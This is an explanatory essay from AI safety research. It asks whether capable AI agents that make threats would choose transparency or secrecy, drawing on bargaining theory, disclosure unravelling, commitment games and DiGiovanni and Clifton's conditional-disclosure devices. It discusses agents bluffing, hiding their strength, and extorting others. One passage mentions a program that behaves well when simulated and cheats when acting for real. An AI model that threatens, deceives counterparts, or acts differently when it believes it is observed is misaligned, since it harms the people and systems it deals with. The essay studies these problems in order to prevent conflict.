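# Would capable agents that make threats choose transparency, or secrecy and deception?

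## What a threat needs, and why transparency might prevent mistakes

A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies with a demand. Examples include a kidnapper demanding a ransom, a state massing troops on a border to force a concession, and criminals locking a hospital's files until it pays. Political scientists study threats as a form of coercion, which they call deterrence when the demand is to refrain from something and compellence when the demand is to do something. Economists study them in bargaining theory, the mathematics of how parties with opposed interests divide what they both want. More recently, a small group of researchers has asked how threats would work between very capable artificial agents, which might inspect one another's workings or bind themselves to a course of action in ways that people cannot.

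A threatener knows how strong it is, what it cares about and whether it means what it says, while its target has to guess. Information that one party has and the other lacks is called private information. An agent is transparent when others can verify its relevant information and the rule by which it decides, and opaque when they cannot, whether or not it chose to be. Some people expect highly capable agents to be transparent to one another, and conclude that such agents would almost never carry out a threat by mistake. That conclusion depends on whether agents that make threats would want to be transparent, since they can gain from secrecy and bluffing.

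### Credibility and assurance

A target has reason to give in to a threat only if it believes that refusing will bring the harm and that complying will avert it. The first belief makes the threat credible, and the second depends on assurance, a believable promise that the harm will not follow if the target complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that coercion needs both, and note that scholars have only recently begun to give assurance enough attention. In a profile by Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientist Reid Pauly illustrates the point with an example from Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, in which anyone who says "Stop or I'll shoot" also implies that they won't shoot if the target stops.

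An example shows how the two beliefs combine. Suppose A demands 30 from B and threatens a harm that would cost B 50. Let *r* be B's estimate of the chance that the harm follows if B refuses, and *s* the chance that it follows even if B pays. On average, B loses 50*r* by refusing and 30 + 50*s* by paying, so B does better to pay only when *r* − *s* is greater than 0.6. A threat that B believes completely (*r* = 1) therefore still fails if B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will do the harm anyway (*s* = 0.5). Similarly, a state that expects to be attacked as soon as it has dismantled its weapons has no reason to dismantle them, however severe the threat.

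Carrying out a threat also harms the threatener. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda on preventing disastrous conflict between AI systems, lists the direct loss from causing harm and, in some cases, the risk of retaliation or legal action. Suppose A's loss is 5. Once B has refused, harming B would lose A another 5 without gaining it the 30, so B has reason to doubt that A would carry out the threat.

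Perhaps B should not, because A is bluffing and would let the matter drop. But A might want to carry out the threat. It may bear B enough ill will to enjoy the harm, or it may deal with many other targets who are watching. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives such signalling effects on third parties as a reason that repeated threats differ from a single one. Or A might have made a commitment, an arrangement that binds it to a future action even if it would then prefer to avoid it. The standard example comes from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window does not want to crash, but can no longer swerve.

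An agent that is bluffing, one that would enjoy the harm and one that has bound itself to carry out its threat can all make the same demand in the same words. Game theorists call the possible versions of an agent that others cannot tell apart its types, and they call its willingness to accept the losses from carrying out or resisting a threat its resolve. If B pays a bluffer, it loses 30 unnecessarily, but nobody is harmed. If B refuses an agent that meant its threat, that agent carries it out. A also carries out its threat when B complies but A wrongly believes that it did not, or when A has bound itself and threatens somebody who has also bound itself never to pay.

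### Why fight at all?

It is puzzling that threats are ever carried out. The political scientist James Fearon analyzed this puzzle for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He started from the fact that war harms both sides. If they could foresee the outcome, both would gain by agreeing to it in advance instead of fighting.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a fight for it 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 50 to A (60% of 100, less 10) and 30 to B (40% of 100, less 10). A prefers any split that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any split that gives A less than 70, since that leaves B more than 30. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to a fight. In Fearon's general form, with the prize scaled to 1, a probability *p* that A wins, and costs *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, this bargaining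 range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a range exists whenever fighting costs anything, and a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal.

The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize. These assumptions are mild. If the parties can't split the prize itself, they can add side payments or draw lots. Clifton's agenda adapts a case from Powell (2006) in which two countries dispute a territory and let a war simulator that both trust decide who gets it. Each country has the same chance of winning as it would in a war and avoids the losses of fighting.

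Disagreement about the odds of winning can partly explain why parties fight even though a better deal always exists. If A thinks it would win 80% of the time and B puts its own chances at 60%, A will insist on at least 70 and B on at least 50, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon thought this explanation incomplete. He adopted the economist John Harsanyi's principle that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. Rational agents who disagree must therefore each know something the other does not, and both could gain by sharing it. So ignorance alone cannot explain a war between rational states, and a full explanation must include what keeps them from sharing what they know.

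One answer is that they have incentives to misrepresent. Each side wants to avoid the fight but also wants a bigger share. In the example, B would settle for anything above 30. If B could persuade A that fighting would do it no harm, A would have to leave it at least 40. B would like A to believe this whether or not it is true, so B will say it either way, and A learns nothing from hearing it. An agent that cannot tell how much a fight would harm its opponent must weigh a larger demand against a larger risk of a fight, which Powell calls a risk-return trade-off.

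Fearon's example is July 1914, when the German government could have asked Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. The Russians in effect told it. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threatening language or military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight, because Russia would have issued them even if it had no intention of fighting. On 18 July the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly Berlin stood behind Austria and avoided putting a pointed question to London, because he feared looking like the aggressor. These leaders failed to learn each other's intentions even though all of them would have given up a great deal to avoid the war that followed.

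(Private information is one of two explanations that Fearon finds convincing. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see the deal but at least one would have reason to break it later.)

The reasoning about war also applies to threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, with the payment as the price and the withheld harm as the goods. Clifton likewise classes carrying out a threat as an inefficiency, much like going to war. With the numbers used earlier, B does better making any payment below 50 than suffering the harm, and A does better receiving any payment than spending 5 to inflict it. But unlike a buyer and seller, who are both glad to have met, B would much rather that A had never appeared.

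Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applied Fearon's point to factions with different values that compete to control the future. He wondered whether agents who treated one another's estimates as evidence would ever disagree about who would win. He added in a parenthesis that each side might have incentives to deceive the other about its ability, and that possibility creates most of the difficulty.

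### The argument from transparency

Germany in 1914 could not look inside the Russian cabinet, but more capable agents might be able to look inside each other. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that artificial general intelligences (AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's) could copy themselves and let their counterparts examine the copies until satisfied about which commitments were in place. He gives this as a reason for optimism before setting out reasons for doubt.

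This leads easily to the claim that capable agents would almost never carry out threats, because they read one another accurately. If a target sees that the threatener is really committed, it gives in, since losing 30 is better than losing 50. If it sees a bluff, it refuses and comes to no harm, so bluffing is no longer worthwhile. And if the threatener sees that the target has bound itself to refuse whatever happens, it makes no threat, because carrying one out would harm the threatener and gain it nothing. Threats are then carried out only when one agent misreads another, and these errors approach zero as agents grow more capable.

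This is a good argument because it doesn't depend on goodwill or shared values. It assumes only that carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off and that agents avoid such losses. The running example shows how much transparency can help. Suppose that half of those who threaten B have truly bound themselves and half are bluffing, and that B trusts all of them to keep their word if it pays. If B can't tell them apart, it puts *r* at 0.5, below the 0.6 at which paying makes sense. It refuses everybody, suffers the harm half the time, and loses 25 on average. If B can tell them apart, it pays the committed threateners and ignores the bluffers, for an average loss of 15. The committed threateners each collect 30 instead of losing 5. The bluffers still get nothing, so nobody is worse off, and no harm occurs.

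This argument has limits even if we grant its assumptions. An agent spiteful enough to value its target's suffering loses nothing by carrying out a threat, so it has no reason to spare a target that has committed to refusing. Clifton thinks this extreme case is unlikely but notes that milder spite still narrows the range of acceptable deals. Two agents may also bind themselves before either can see what the other has done, and openness afterwards will not undo incompatible commitments. Transparency can even encourage agents to rush to commit. A country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device, but, as Clifton remarks in his agenda, a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver cannot see it go. A defender of the argument can accept all this and still hold that agents able to read each other would avoid carrying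 out most of the threats that they would otherwise carry out because of mistaken beliefs.

The opening premise, "Capable agents read one another accurately," needs more attention because it conflates the reader's skill with the openness of the agent being read. Capability makes agents better at reading others, but it also makes them better at concealing themselves if they prefer to, and an agent that hands over a copy of itself has chosen to do so. The assumption of openness has some precedent, since *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* lists mutually transparent architectures as the classical approach in AI safety. But the decision to be open looks different if seven in ten of the threateners in the example are committed. B still can't tell them apart, so it now puts *r* at 0.7 and pays everyone. The bluffers collect 30 each, all of which they would lose if B could see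 inside them.

Committed threateners don't have the bluffers' reason to hide, and their openness might expose the bluffers through unravelling, in which the strongest type discloses, then the next strongest, until observers can infer that those who stay silent are weak. Whether this happens depends on what else disclosure would reveal. Bluffers may not agree to transparency.

### Why executed threats matter

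In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of a series of essays on how good the long-term future could be, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that executed threats would be very bad. Any claim that threats will almost never be executed is therefore worth testing closely. Moorhouse and MacAskill think groups with different moral views might each get most of what they want by trading with one another, but that threats could spoil this. In their example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he does not value at all. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

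If Alice then carries out the threat, the damage may be far out of proportion to the resources she spends on it. If 1% of all resources went into executed threats, and a unit spent on harm did a hundred times as much bad as a unit spent well does good, the harm would cancel out everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons harm could weigh this heavily. Some moral views count suffering for more than happiness. Others limit how much good there can be but not how much bad, and don't let a surplus of one make up for the other. It may also take fewer resources to produce something terrible than to produce anything good enough to compensate for it. They find that most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, and conclude that people should try hard to prevent them, even if that requires some sacrifice. MacAskill's summary, *Will morally motivated actors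 steer us towards a near-best future?*, says that unprevented threats could leave the future "worse than nothing".

The points above concern how bad executed threats would be, and the Forethought essay doesn't estimate how often they would occur. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not looked into threats in any depth, and that very little public writing on the subject exists, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely and researchers are reluctant to spread their work. If the argument from transparency is sound, threats would almost never be executed, and much of the worry goes away. Some would remain, since every threat could succeed without being executed. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the best values, who may be the least willing to threaten others, could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is ever carried out.

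### Wanting transparency, achieving it and doing without

Even if capable agents could be transparent, we need a further argument to conclude that they would be. If they would not be, we need another to conclude that they would carry out many threats.

Whether agents want transparency depends on who gains by letting others look, who gains by hiding, and whether hiding is still worthwhile given the suspicion it raises. Achieving transparency is a separate, technical problem. An agent may want to prove its intentions but be unable to, because the other side must verify that the copy it examined matches the agent that will act. Clifton likewise distinguishes between agents that don't disclose what they know because they can't and those that can but have no incentive to.

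Opacity does not always lead to harm. In the example, B's ignorance led to harm half the time when half of the threateners were committed, but to no harm when seven in ten were, because B then gave in to everybody. Partial improvements in openness might not help. Clifton warns that small gains in the ability to make credible commitments and disclose private information could make conflict worse, for instance by emboldening agents to commit to threats more often, even if perfect ability would remove the problems of commitment and private information.

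## The case that capable agents would reveal themselves

A threatener that would carry out its threat gets less if its target suspects a bluff. Suppose again that seven in ten of the agents threatening B are committed, the rest are bluffing, and B can't tell which are which. B would lose 35 on average by refusing (70% of 50), so no threatener can get more than 35 from it. A committed threatener that could prove its commitment could ask for almost 50. Once all the committed threateners had offered proof, B would know that any threatener without it was bluffing and would give it nothing.

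B gains nothing from this, because it used to pay 35 to every threatener and now pays 50 to seven in ten, which averages the same. What the bluffers used to receive now goes to the serious threateners. But the serious ones now have a selfish reason to be transparent, and hiding no longer works for the bluffers.

### When silence gives weakness away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described this kind of unravelling in 1981, using a seller who can prove the quality of a product to a buyer. The argument works just as well with many levels of strength as with two. Suppose everyone knows that A has committed itself, but B doesn't know how much harm A can do. The harm could be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, and B thinks each is equally likely. A can prove its level at no cost and cannot fake the proof. B will pay up to the amount of harm it expects.

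| Levels still silent | Most that B pays a silent A | Strongest silent level, which gains by offering proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 40 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | none |

If A stays silent at every level, B pays the average of 30. An A that can do 50 does better by proving it. B then knows that a silent A can do at most 40, and lowers its payment to 25. Now an A that can do 40 also does better by proving it. The same reasoning applies at each lower level until only an A that can do 10 has nothing to gain from proof, and B can infer its level from its silence.

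The agents can skip these steps if B works out in advance where they lead. B then treats any silent A as a 10 from the start, and every stronger A offers proof at once. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, give a precise account of this scepticism, which they trace to Milgrom. When several types of A could have made a statement, B should attribute it to one that none of the others would want to be mistaken for. If A proves only that it can do at least 30, B pays 30, so A gains nothing by being vague.

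Many of these agents would have preferred general secrecy. Compared with a world in which nobody can prove anything, the 10 agent loses 20 and the 20 agent loses 10, while only the 40 and 50 agents gain. The 20 agent discloses anyway, because B would otherwise take it for a 10. So even if weak agents would rather stay hidden, they may not manage it.

Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, looked for conditions under which agents reveal everything before they play a game against one another. As Hagenbach and colleagues restate the approach, it must be possible to rank an agent's types so that each type would gain from being mistaken for any higher one. Each type must also be able to prove that it is not a lower one. If both conditions hold, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone) in which every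 type reveals itself.

A threatener's strength fits these conditions well. Threateners generally want to look more dangerous, and they need only prove a minimum, as when a weapons test shows that a state can do at least a certain amount of damage. Likewise, a target that would lose only 20 from the harm wants the threatener to know it, so the threatener can infer that a silent target would lose more. If both sides disclose, A can set a demand that B would rather meet than suffer the harm, and B will believe the threat behind it.

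Hagenbach and colleagues also show that the argument does not require a ranking. They draw an arrow from each type to every type it would like to pass for, and prove that full disclosure is possible if the arrows form no loop and each type has suitable evidence. A fort with one weak wall is a simple example of a loop. If the north wall is weak, the defenders would like attackers to think it is the south wall, and vice versa. Attackers cannot treat silence as an admission of the worst, because neither type is the worst. Unravelling can also fail when disclosure is costly, when others doubt that an agent could have offered proof, or when the informed side does worse once its type is known, as in the games that *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyzes.

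### Commitments that nobody sees

Unlike strength, a commitment is something an agent chooses, and it has little reason to make one that nobody will notice. Schelling held that a commitment must be irreversible and that the other side must reliably learn of it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the other side may need to observe the commitment perfectly.

In Bagwell's example, two firms choose how much to produce. The leader can produce a large or an ordinary amount, and the follower can give way by producing less or stick to its ordinary amount. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) lists the payoffs, with the leader's first in each pair.

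| | Follower gives way | Follower produces the ordinary amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a large amount** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader produces the ordinary amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better by producing the ordinary amount, whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and chooses the ordinary amount too, so both get 4. If the leader can move first and the follower sees its move, the leader produces the large amount. The follower then gives way, because it gets 2 by doing so and 1 otherwise, and the leader gets 5.

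Now suppose the follower sees the leader's choice correctly 99% of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader has chosen the large amount, it will dismiss any sign of the ordinary amount as one of the 1% of errors and give way regardless. But then the leader can switch to the ordinary amount and collect 6, which would make the follower wrong. If the follower is instead sure that the leader has chosen the ordinary amount, it will ignore any sign of the large one, and the leader can do no better than to choose the ordinary amount. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomizing), and both firms get 4 in it, as they would even if the error rate were one in a million.

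The same problem can arise with threats. Suppose A can build a machine that will automatically harm B if B doesn't pay, but building it takes resources. If B is certain that A has built the machine, and dismisses any contrary evidence as error, B will pay whether or not A has built it, so A does better not to build it. So B has no grounds for certainty unless it can observe the machine without any chance of error.

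Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out strategies that randomize. Bagwell's game with 99% accuracy also has an equilibrium in which the leader produces the large amount 99% of the time. The follower always gives way when it sees the large amount, and gives way about 49% of the time when it sees the ordinary one. Because the leader sometimes does choose the ordinary amount, the follower has a reason to pay attention to what it sees. The leader gets about 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium of this kind survives until accuracy drops below 75%. Van Damme and Hurkens also argue that rational players would choose it, using a theory of equilibrium selection they adapted from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996),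 in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended part of the reply to games with any number of players. Barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation has close approximations in the game with slight noise.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) provides some evidence about which equilibrium people reach. Students played a similar game for five rounds, with a new opponent each time and 20 leaders in each version. When 1% of signals were wrong, 13 leaders committed themselves in the first round and 19 in the last, when 18 of their 19 followers gave way. When 10% were wrong, only 7 leaders committed themselves at first, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but 14 did so by the end, as the students learned to use imperfectly visible commitments.

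Theoretical work on learning supports Bagwell. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, modelled populations of players that drift towards whichever strategies are doing well. Under most of the processes they studied, the leader could end up losing its advantage. In one broad class, which includes many kinds of imitation and gradual improvement, the advantage always disappears in the long run if the population is large enough, which with 1% errors means more than 100 players. Only one process reliably preserved the advantage. In it, players continuously move towards the best reply to what everyone else is doing, which Oechssler and Schlag think requires players to know an unrealistic amount.

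*The Fragility of Commitment* adds that commitment can lose its value even without errors in observation. In many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small cost to see what the leader has done, the payoffs are the same as if it could not see at all, because a follower that is sure of what it will find won't pay to look. Allowing for players who make mistakes restores the value of commitment, which counts against the view that greater rationality makes commitments more effective.

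Everyone in this debate agrees that commitment helps the party that makes it when others can observe it perfectly and at no loss to themselves. If observation is slightly noisy, the leader in the example might get 4.99 or 4, depending on which equilibrium the players reach. A threatener that has bound itself therefore has good reason to make its commitment as easy to inspect as possible. But its target may not want to look. The follower gets 2 when it sees a commitment and 4 when none is visible, so it would be better off if everyone knew that it could not see.

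### Opening up only if the other side is bound

An agent may also have secrets that others could exploit, which makes it unsafe to prove its strength or display its commitments. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) proposed conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals information only if the other side is bound either to disclose in return or not to misuse what it learns.

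The proposal builds on work about programs that read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a solution that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. If both submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against anything else, both cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Schelling had already suggested in 1956 that a player should commit to a conditional choice. In 2010 Adam Kalai and colleagues extended the idea to any device that commits a player to an action depending on the other players' devices. According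 to Clifton's summary of their result, players who can also randomize together can reach any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off.

These results assumed that the players had no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the effect of private information with an example of two countries on the verge of war. They use algebra, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each country 10. Country 2's army is either strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that country 2's army is strong. Country 1 makes a single offer, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight.

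A war is worth 20 to country 2 if it is weak and 50 if it is strong. If country 1 offers 50, country 2 accepts either way and country 1 keeps 50. If country 1 offers 20, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 keeps 80, but a strong country 2 fights, and the war is worth 30 to country 1. Offering 20 therefore gets country 1 an average of 67.5, so it makes that offer even though it leads to war if country 2 is strong.

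A strong country 2 would like to invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also find its weak point, which is in one of two places. Suppose country 1 would gain 10 and country 2 would lose 20 if a sneak attack hit the right place, while country 1 would lose 15 if it hit the wrong one. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, but it will once it knows where to strike. After an inspection, it would offer a strong country 2 the 50 needed to avoid war and then attack, leaving country 2 with 30. Country 2 does better by refusing the inspection and fighting, which gives it an expected 50. This is the same loop as with the fort, since a country with either weak point would like to pass for one with the other.

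With conditional disclosure, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 60 to a strong army and not to exploit the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 60 instead of 50, and country 1 keeps 40 instead of the 30 it would expect from fighting that army.

If country 2 could show its army without exposing the weak point, ordinary unravelling would be enough to make it do so. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that this will always be possible, because an artificial agent might have to share its source code or all the parameters of a neural network that has no clean divisions between its parts. They also construct a case in which an agent can reveal exactly as much as it likes and wasteful fights still occur. A village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, with tougher warriors higher up, and an enemy wants to land its paratroopers close to them. The village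 wants the landing to be high on the mountain, as far from its homes as possible. It reveals the camp only if the warriors are high enough, and some villages that stay silent end up in fights that a deal would have avoided.

#### The device and the theorem

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's general model, each agent learns its own type, and then all the agents submit devices at the same time. Agent *i*'s device contains two rules. The response rule, *r*<sub>i</sub>(*d*<sub>−i</sub>, *c*), picks an action based on the other agents' devices, *d*<sub>−i</sub>, and a random signal *c* that all agents can see. The disclosure rule, *y*<sub>i</sub>(*d*<sub>−i</sub>), assigns each other agent a 1 if *i* reveals its full type to that agent and a 0 if it reveals nothing. An agent's action can also depend on what the others have revealed to it.

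They then prove a folk theorem, a kind of result that describes all the outcomes self-interested players can sustain. An outcome can occur in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. It must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan, possibly including a lottery, would produce it. It must also give every type of every agent at least as much as that type could get if all the other agents tried to minimize its payoff. The others may share their types with each other, but not with the agent they are punishing.

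For any outcome that meets both conditions, the proof describes devices that produce it. Each agent's device checks whether the others are the ones designed for that outcome. If they are, it reveals the agent's type and plays the agent's part. If one agent has submitted a different device, the remaining devices reveal nothing to that agent and punish it as severely as they can. By the second condition, no agent can gain by submitting a different device. At least one efficient outcome always meets both conditions, so efficient agreement is always possible in equilibrium.

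This goes further than a 2013 theorem by Françoise Forges about conditional commitments between agents that have private information but cannot prove it. Those agents can sustain a deal only if no type would prefer to pretend to be another. For example, they could not sustain a deal that gives country 2 a payoff of 60 if it is strong and 30 if it is weak, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong. If country 2 had to prove its strength, a weak country 2 could not get 60 by making that claim.

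The theorem needs strong assumptions. Every agent must be able to prove its type and unable to fake one. The devices must bind the agents completely, and each device must recognize the others without error. The agents must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, and they must be able to withhold information from an agent that deviates. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency and ability to commit that the theorem requires. They present the model as an ideal for agents without a trusted third party.

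#### A program that does it

Devices that accept only particular counterparts are brittle. For example, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will punish a program that behaves identically but is written differently. Oesterheld's alternative responds to its counterpart's behavior. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its counterpart and does whatever the counterpart would do against it. Two such programs would simulate each other forever without ε, which guarantees that one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates unconditionally. Every simulation above it then cooperates too.

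DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted this program to agents with private information. Their version first checks whether the other programs would disclose their types to it, and punishes if any would not. If all would, it checks whether they would also play their parts in the agreed plan, and plays its own part only if they would. It reveals its type to another agent only if that agent's program would disclose in return and act as the plan requires, which includes helping to punish anyone who breaks it. With a small probability it skips some of these checks, so that the programs don't simulate each other forever.

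With several agents, each simulation starts several more, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore have all the programs use the same random numbers, so that they skip the checks together. A program is never told how many layers deep it is in a simulation. If it were, it could behave well when simulated and cheat when its actions were real.

Skipping checks lets an agent gain a little by cheating. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an agent can gain at most *u*((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1) by submitting a different program, where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If *u* is 100 and ε is 1%, the most an agent can gain is about 2. The program will also occasionally punish an agent that would have cooperated. How to build such a program with machine learning remains an open question, although DiGiovanni and Clifton think learned strategies could replace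 the parts that make decisions.

### Copies in a sealed box

An agent that lets others read its code may expose the secrets it wanted to disclose only under certain conditions. By the time two agents have read each other's conditions for disclosure, they can no longer withhold those secrets. One remedy is to separate the code that governs an agent's strategy from the code that holds its private information, and to show only the strategy code.

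DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that the agents put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read one another's code in full but cannot act on anything outside. They work out what each agent's device would do and report only the resulting actions and disclosures to the originals. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The agents don't need a mediator, since their copies make all the decisions and the box only prevents leaks. In Clifton's version, the copies send back only the private information needed to reach a bargain.

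In the war story, the copies would learn how strong country 2's army is and where its weak point is, but country 1 would learn only that it should offer 60. Cryptographic methods that let parties jointly compute a result without revealing their inputs to one another might serve the same purpose as the box. All of this still depends on each copy matching the agent outside the box.

Agents without such technology may still exchange secrets. Blume and Park (2022), in *Quid pro quo*, study rivals who can disclose information to each other, although one is certain to lose as soon as the other learns the truth. They find that the rivals can exchange information in equilibrium, generally by taking turns and revealing a little at a time. Each discloses either because it expects something in return or because it can learn from the other's failure to act on the disclosure.

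### The deal exists, but agents may not choose it

The folk theorem shows that agents with these devices always have an efficient equilibrium available, but they may not reach one. The theorem covers every outcome that meets its two conditions, including many wasteful ones. In the war story, the offer of 20, followed by war when the army is strong, also meets the conditions, so two countries with perfect devices could still fight.

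Clifton argues that agents who fail to disclose conditionally must be unable to, since an efficient equilibrium is always available to them. That follows only if agents choose an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists, and Clifton lists failure to do so as a separate cause of conflict. He thinks agents are unlikely to coordinate on an inefficient equilibrium, and is more concerned that they will fail to coordinate at all.

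The war story suggests why. A deal that gives 60 to country 2 if it is strong and 30 if it is weak leaves country 1 with 62.5 on average. Country 1 was getting 67.5 by making low offers and sometimes fighting. It would prefer a deal that gives country 2 only 50 if strong and 20 if weak, the least that each type would accept, because it would then keep 72.5 on average. Both deals are efficient, and the devices could enforce either. Country 2 would hold country 1 to the first deal with a threat, by committing to punish it for submitting any other device.

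The range is even wider in the case of A and B. An agreement in which B pays nothing and A does no harm is efficient, but so is one in which B pays 49 to avoid a loss of 50. Conditional disclosure can support both. Suppose that A's device demands 45 and B's device will pay at most 5. The agents submit their devices at the same time, so neither can adjust to the other's demand. Each device reads the other perfectly but classifies it as a breach of the plan. B's device therefore pays nothing, A's device inflicts the harm, and both agents are worse off than under either plan.

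DiGiovanni and Clifton recognize this problem. They write that when several outcomes are efficient and arguably fair, agents will need to agree on which one to aim for or be flexible about it. They add that AI systems from different developers may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. Clifton suggests layered commitments, under which agents whose demands clash would try a further bargaining procedure before carrying out any punishment. Both agents would still have to build compatible procedures into their devices before they met.

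## The case for keeping strength and intentions secret

Conditional disclosure stops others from exploiting an agent's secrets, but even an agent with no vulnerability to protect may get a better deal if others can't read it. Suppose again that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, that A would win a fight 60% of the time, and that fighting would cost A 10. This time A doesn't know what fighting would cost B. A fight is worth 30 to B if that cost is 10, and nothing if it is 40.

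A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A demands 70, B accepts and keeps 30, whether its cost of fighting is high or low. If A demands all 100, B gives in when its cost is high, because fighting would also leave it with nothing. When its cost is low, B fights, and A gets 50 on average. If *q* is the chance that B's cost is high, demanding 100 gives A an average of 100*q* + 50(1 − *q*), which is more than 70 only when *q* is above 40%.

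When *q* is below 40%, A demands 70 from everyone. A high-cost B keeps 30, all of which it would lose if A could read it. If *q* is 30%, being able to read B would raise A's average from 70 to 79, and the extra 9 would come entirely from high-cost Bs. Nobody fights in either case, so secrecy only shifts part of the prize from A to B, without wasting any of it.

Above 40%, A demands 100 and a low-cost B fights, which destroys 20. B gets 30 from the fight, the same as it would have kept by proving its cost and handing over 70. The whole loss falls on A, which gets 50 instead of 70. Unravelling starts when the strongest type gains by proving itself, but a low-cost B gains nothing by doing so unless A would share some of what peace saves. Without such a share, even a trivial expense would deter B from proving its cost.

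### When silence gives nothing away

Suppose proof costs A 12 in the earlier example of unravelling, where A could do harm of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 and B paid a silent A the average. An A that can do 50 still offers proof, because it nets 38 instead of 30. B then pays a silent A only 25, so an A that can do 40 also offers proof and nets 28. B's payment to a silent A then drops to 20. An A that can do 30 would net only 18 from proof, so it stays silent, as do the two weaker types, and the process stops. If proof cost more than 20, nobody would offer it.

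Silence is also harder to interpret if an agent may have no proof of its strength. Ronald Dye began a line of research on this problem in 1985. Suppose that proof is free again, but A has it only half the time, perhaps because it has not tested its weapon, and B can't tell whether A has it. An A that can prove it can do 30 or more discloses its proof. An A with proof of only 10 or 20 stays silent, and B, unable to distinguish it from those without proof, pays every silent A about 26. If only one A in ten lacks proof, the payment falls to about 17, and among those with proof, only an A that can do 10 stays silent. Silence therefore protects weak agents more when more agents have an innocent reason for it.

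This uncertainty can also hurt agents that want to be believed. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender that runs one public test and can then run more in private, showing only the results it likes. If the receiver knows how many private tests are possible, the sender can prove it is hiding nothing by running that many uninformative tests and showing them all. If the receiver is uncertain enough about the number, and the sender could gain by showing results selectively, the receiver's suspicion leaves the sender worse off than if it could commit to running no private tests. A state that displays a successful missile test has the same problem if its rivals don't know how many missiles it had available to test.

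Some information exposes a weakness along with a strength. For example, inspectors who verify an army's strength would also find its weak point. In an example from Clifton, a country may be unable to prove its military strength without revealing a secret technology. Its rival knows this, so the rival can't treat the country's silence as an admission of weakness.

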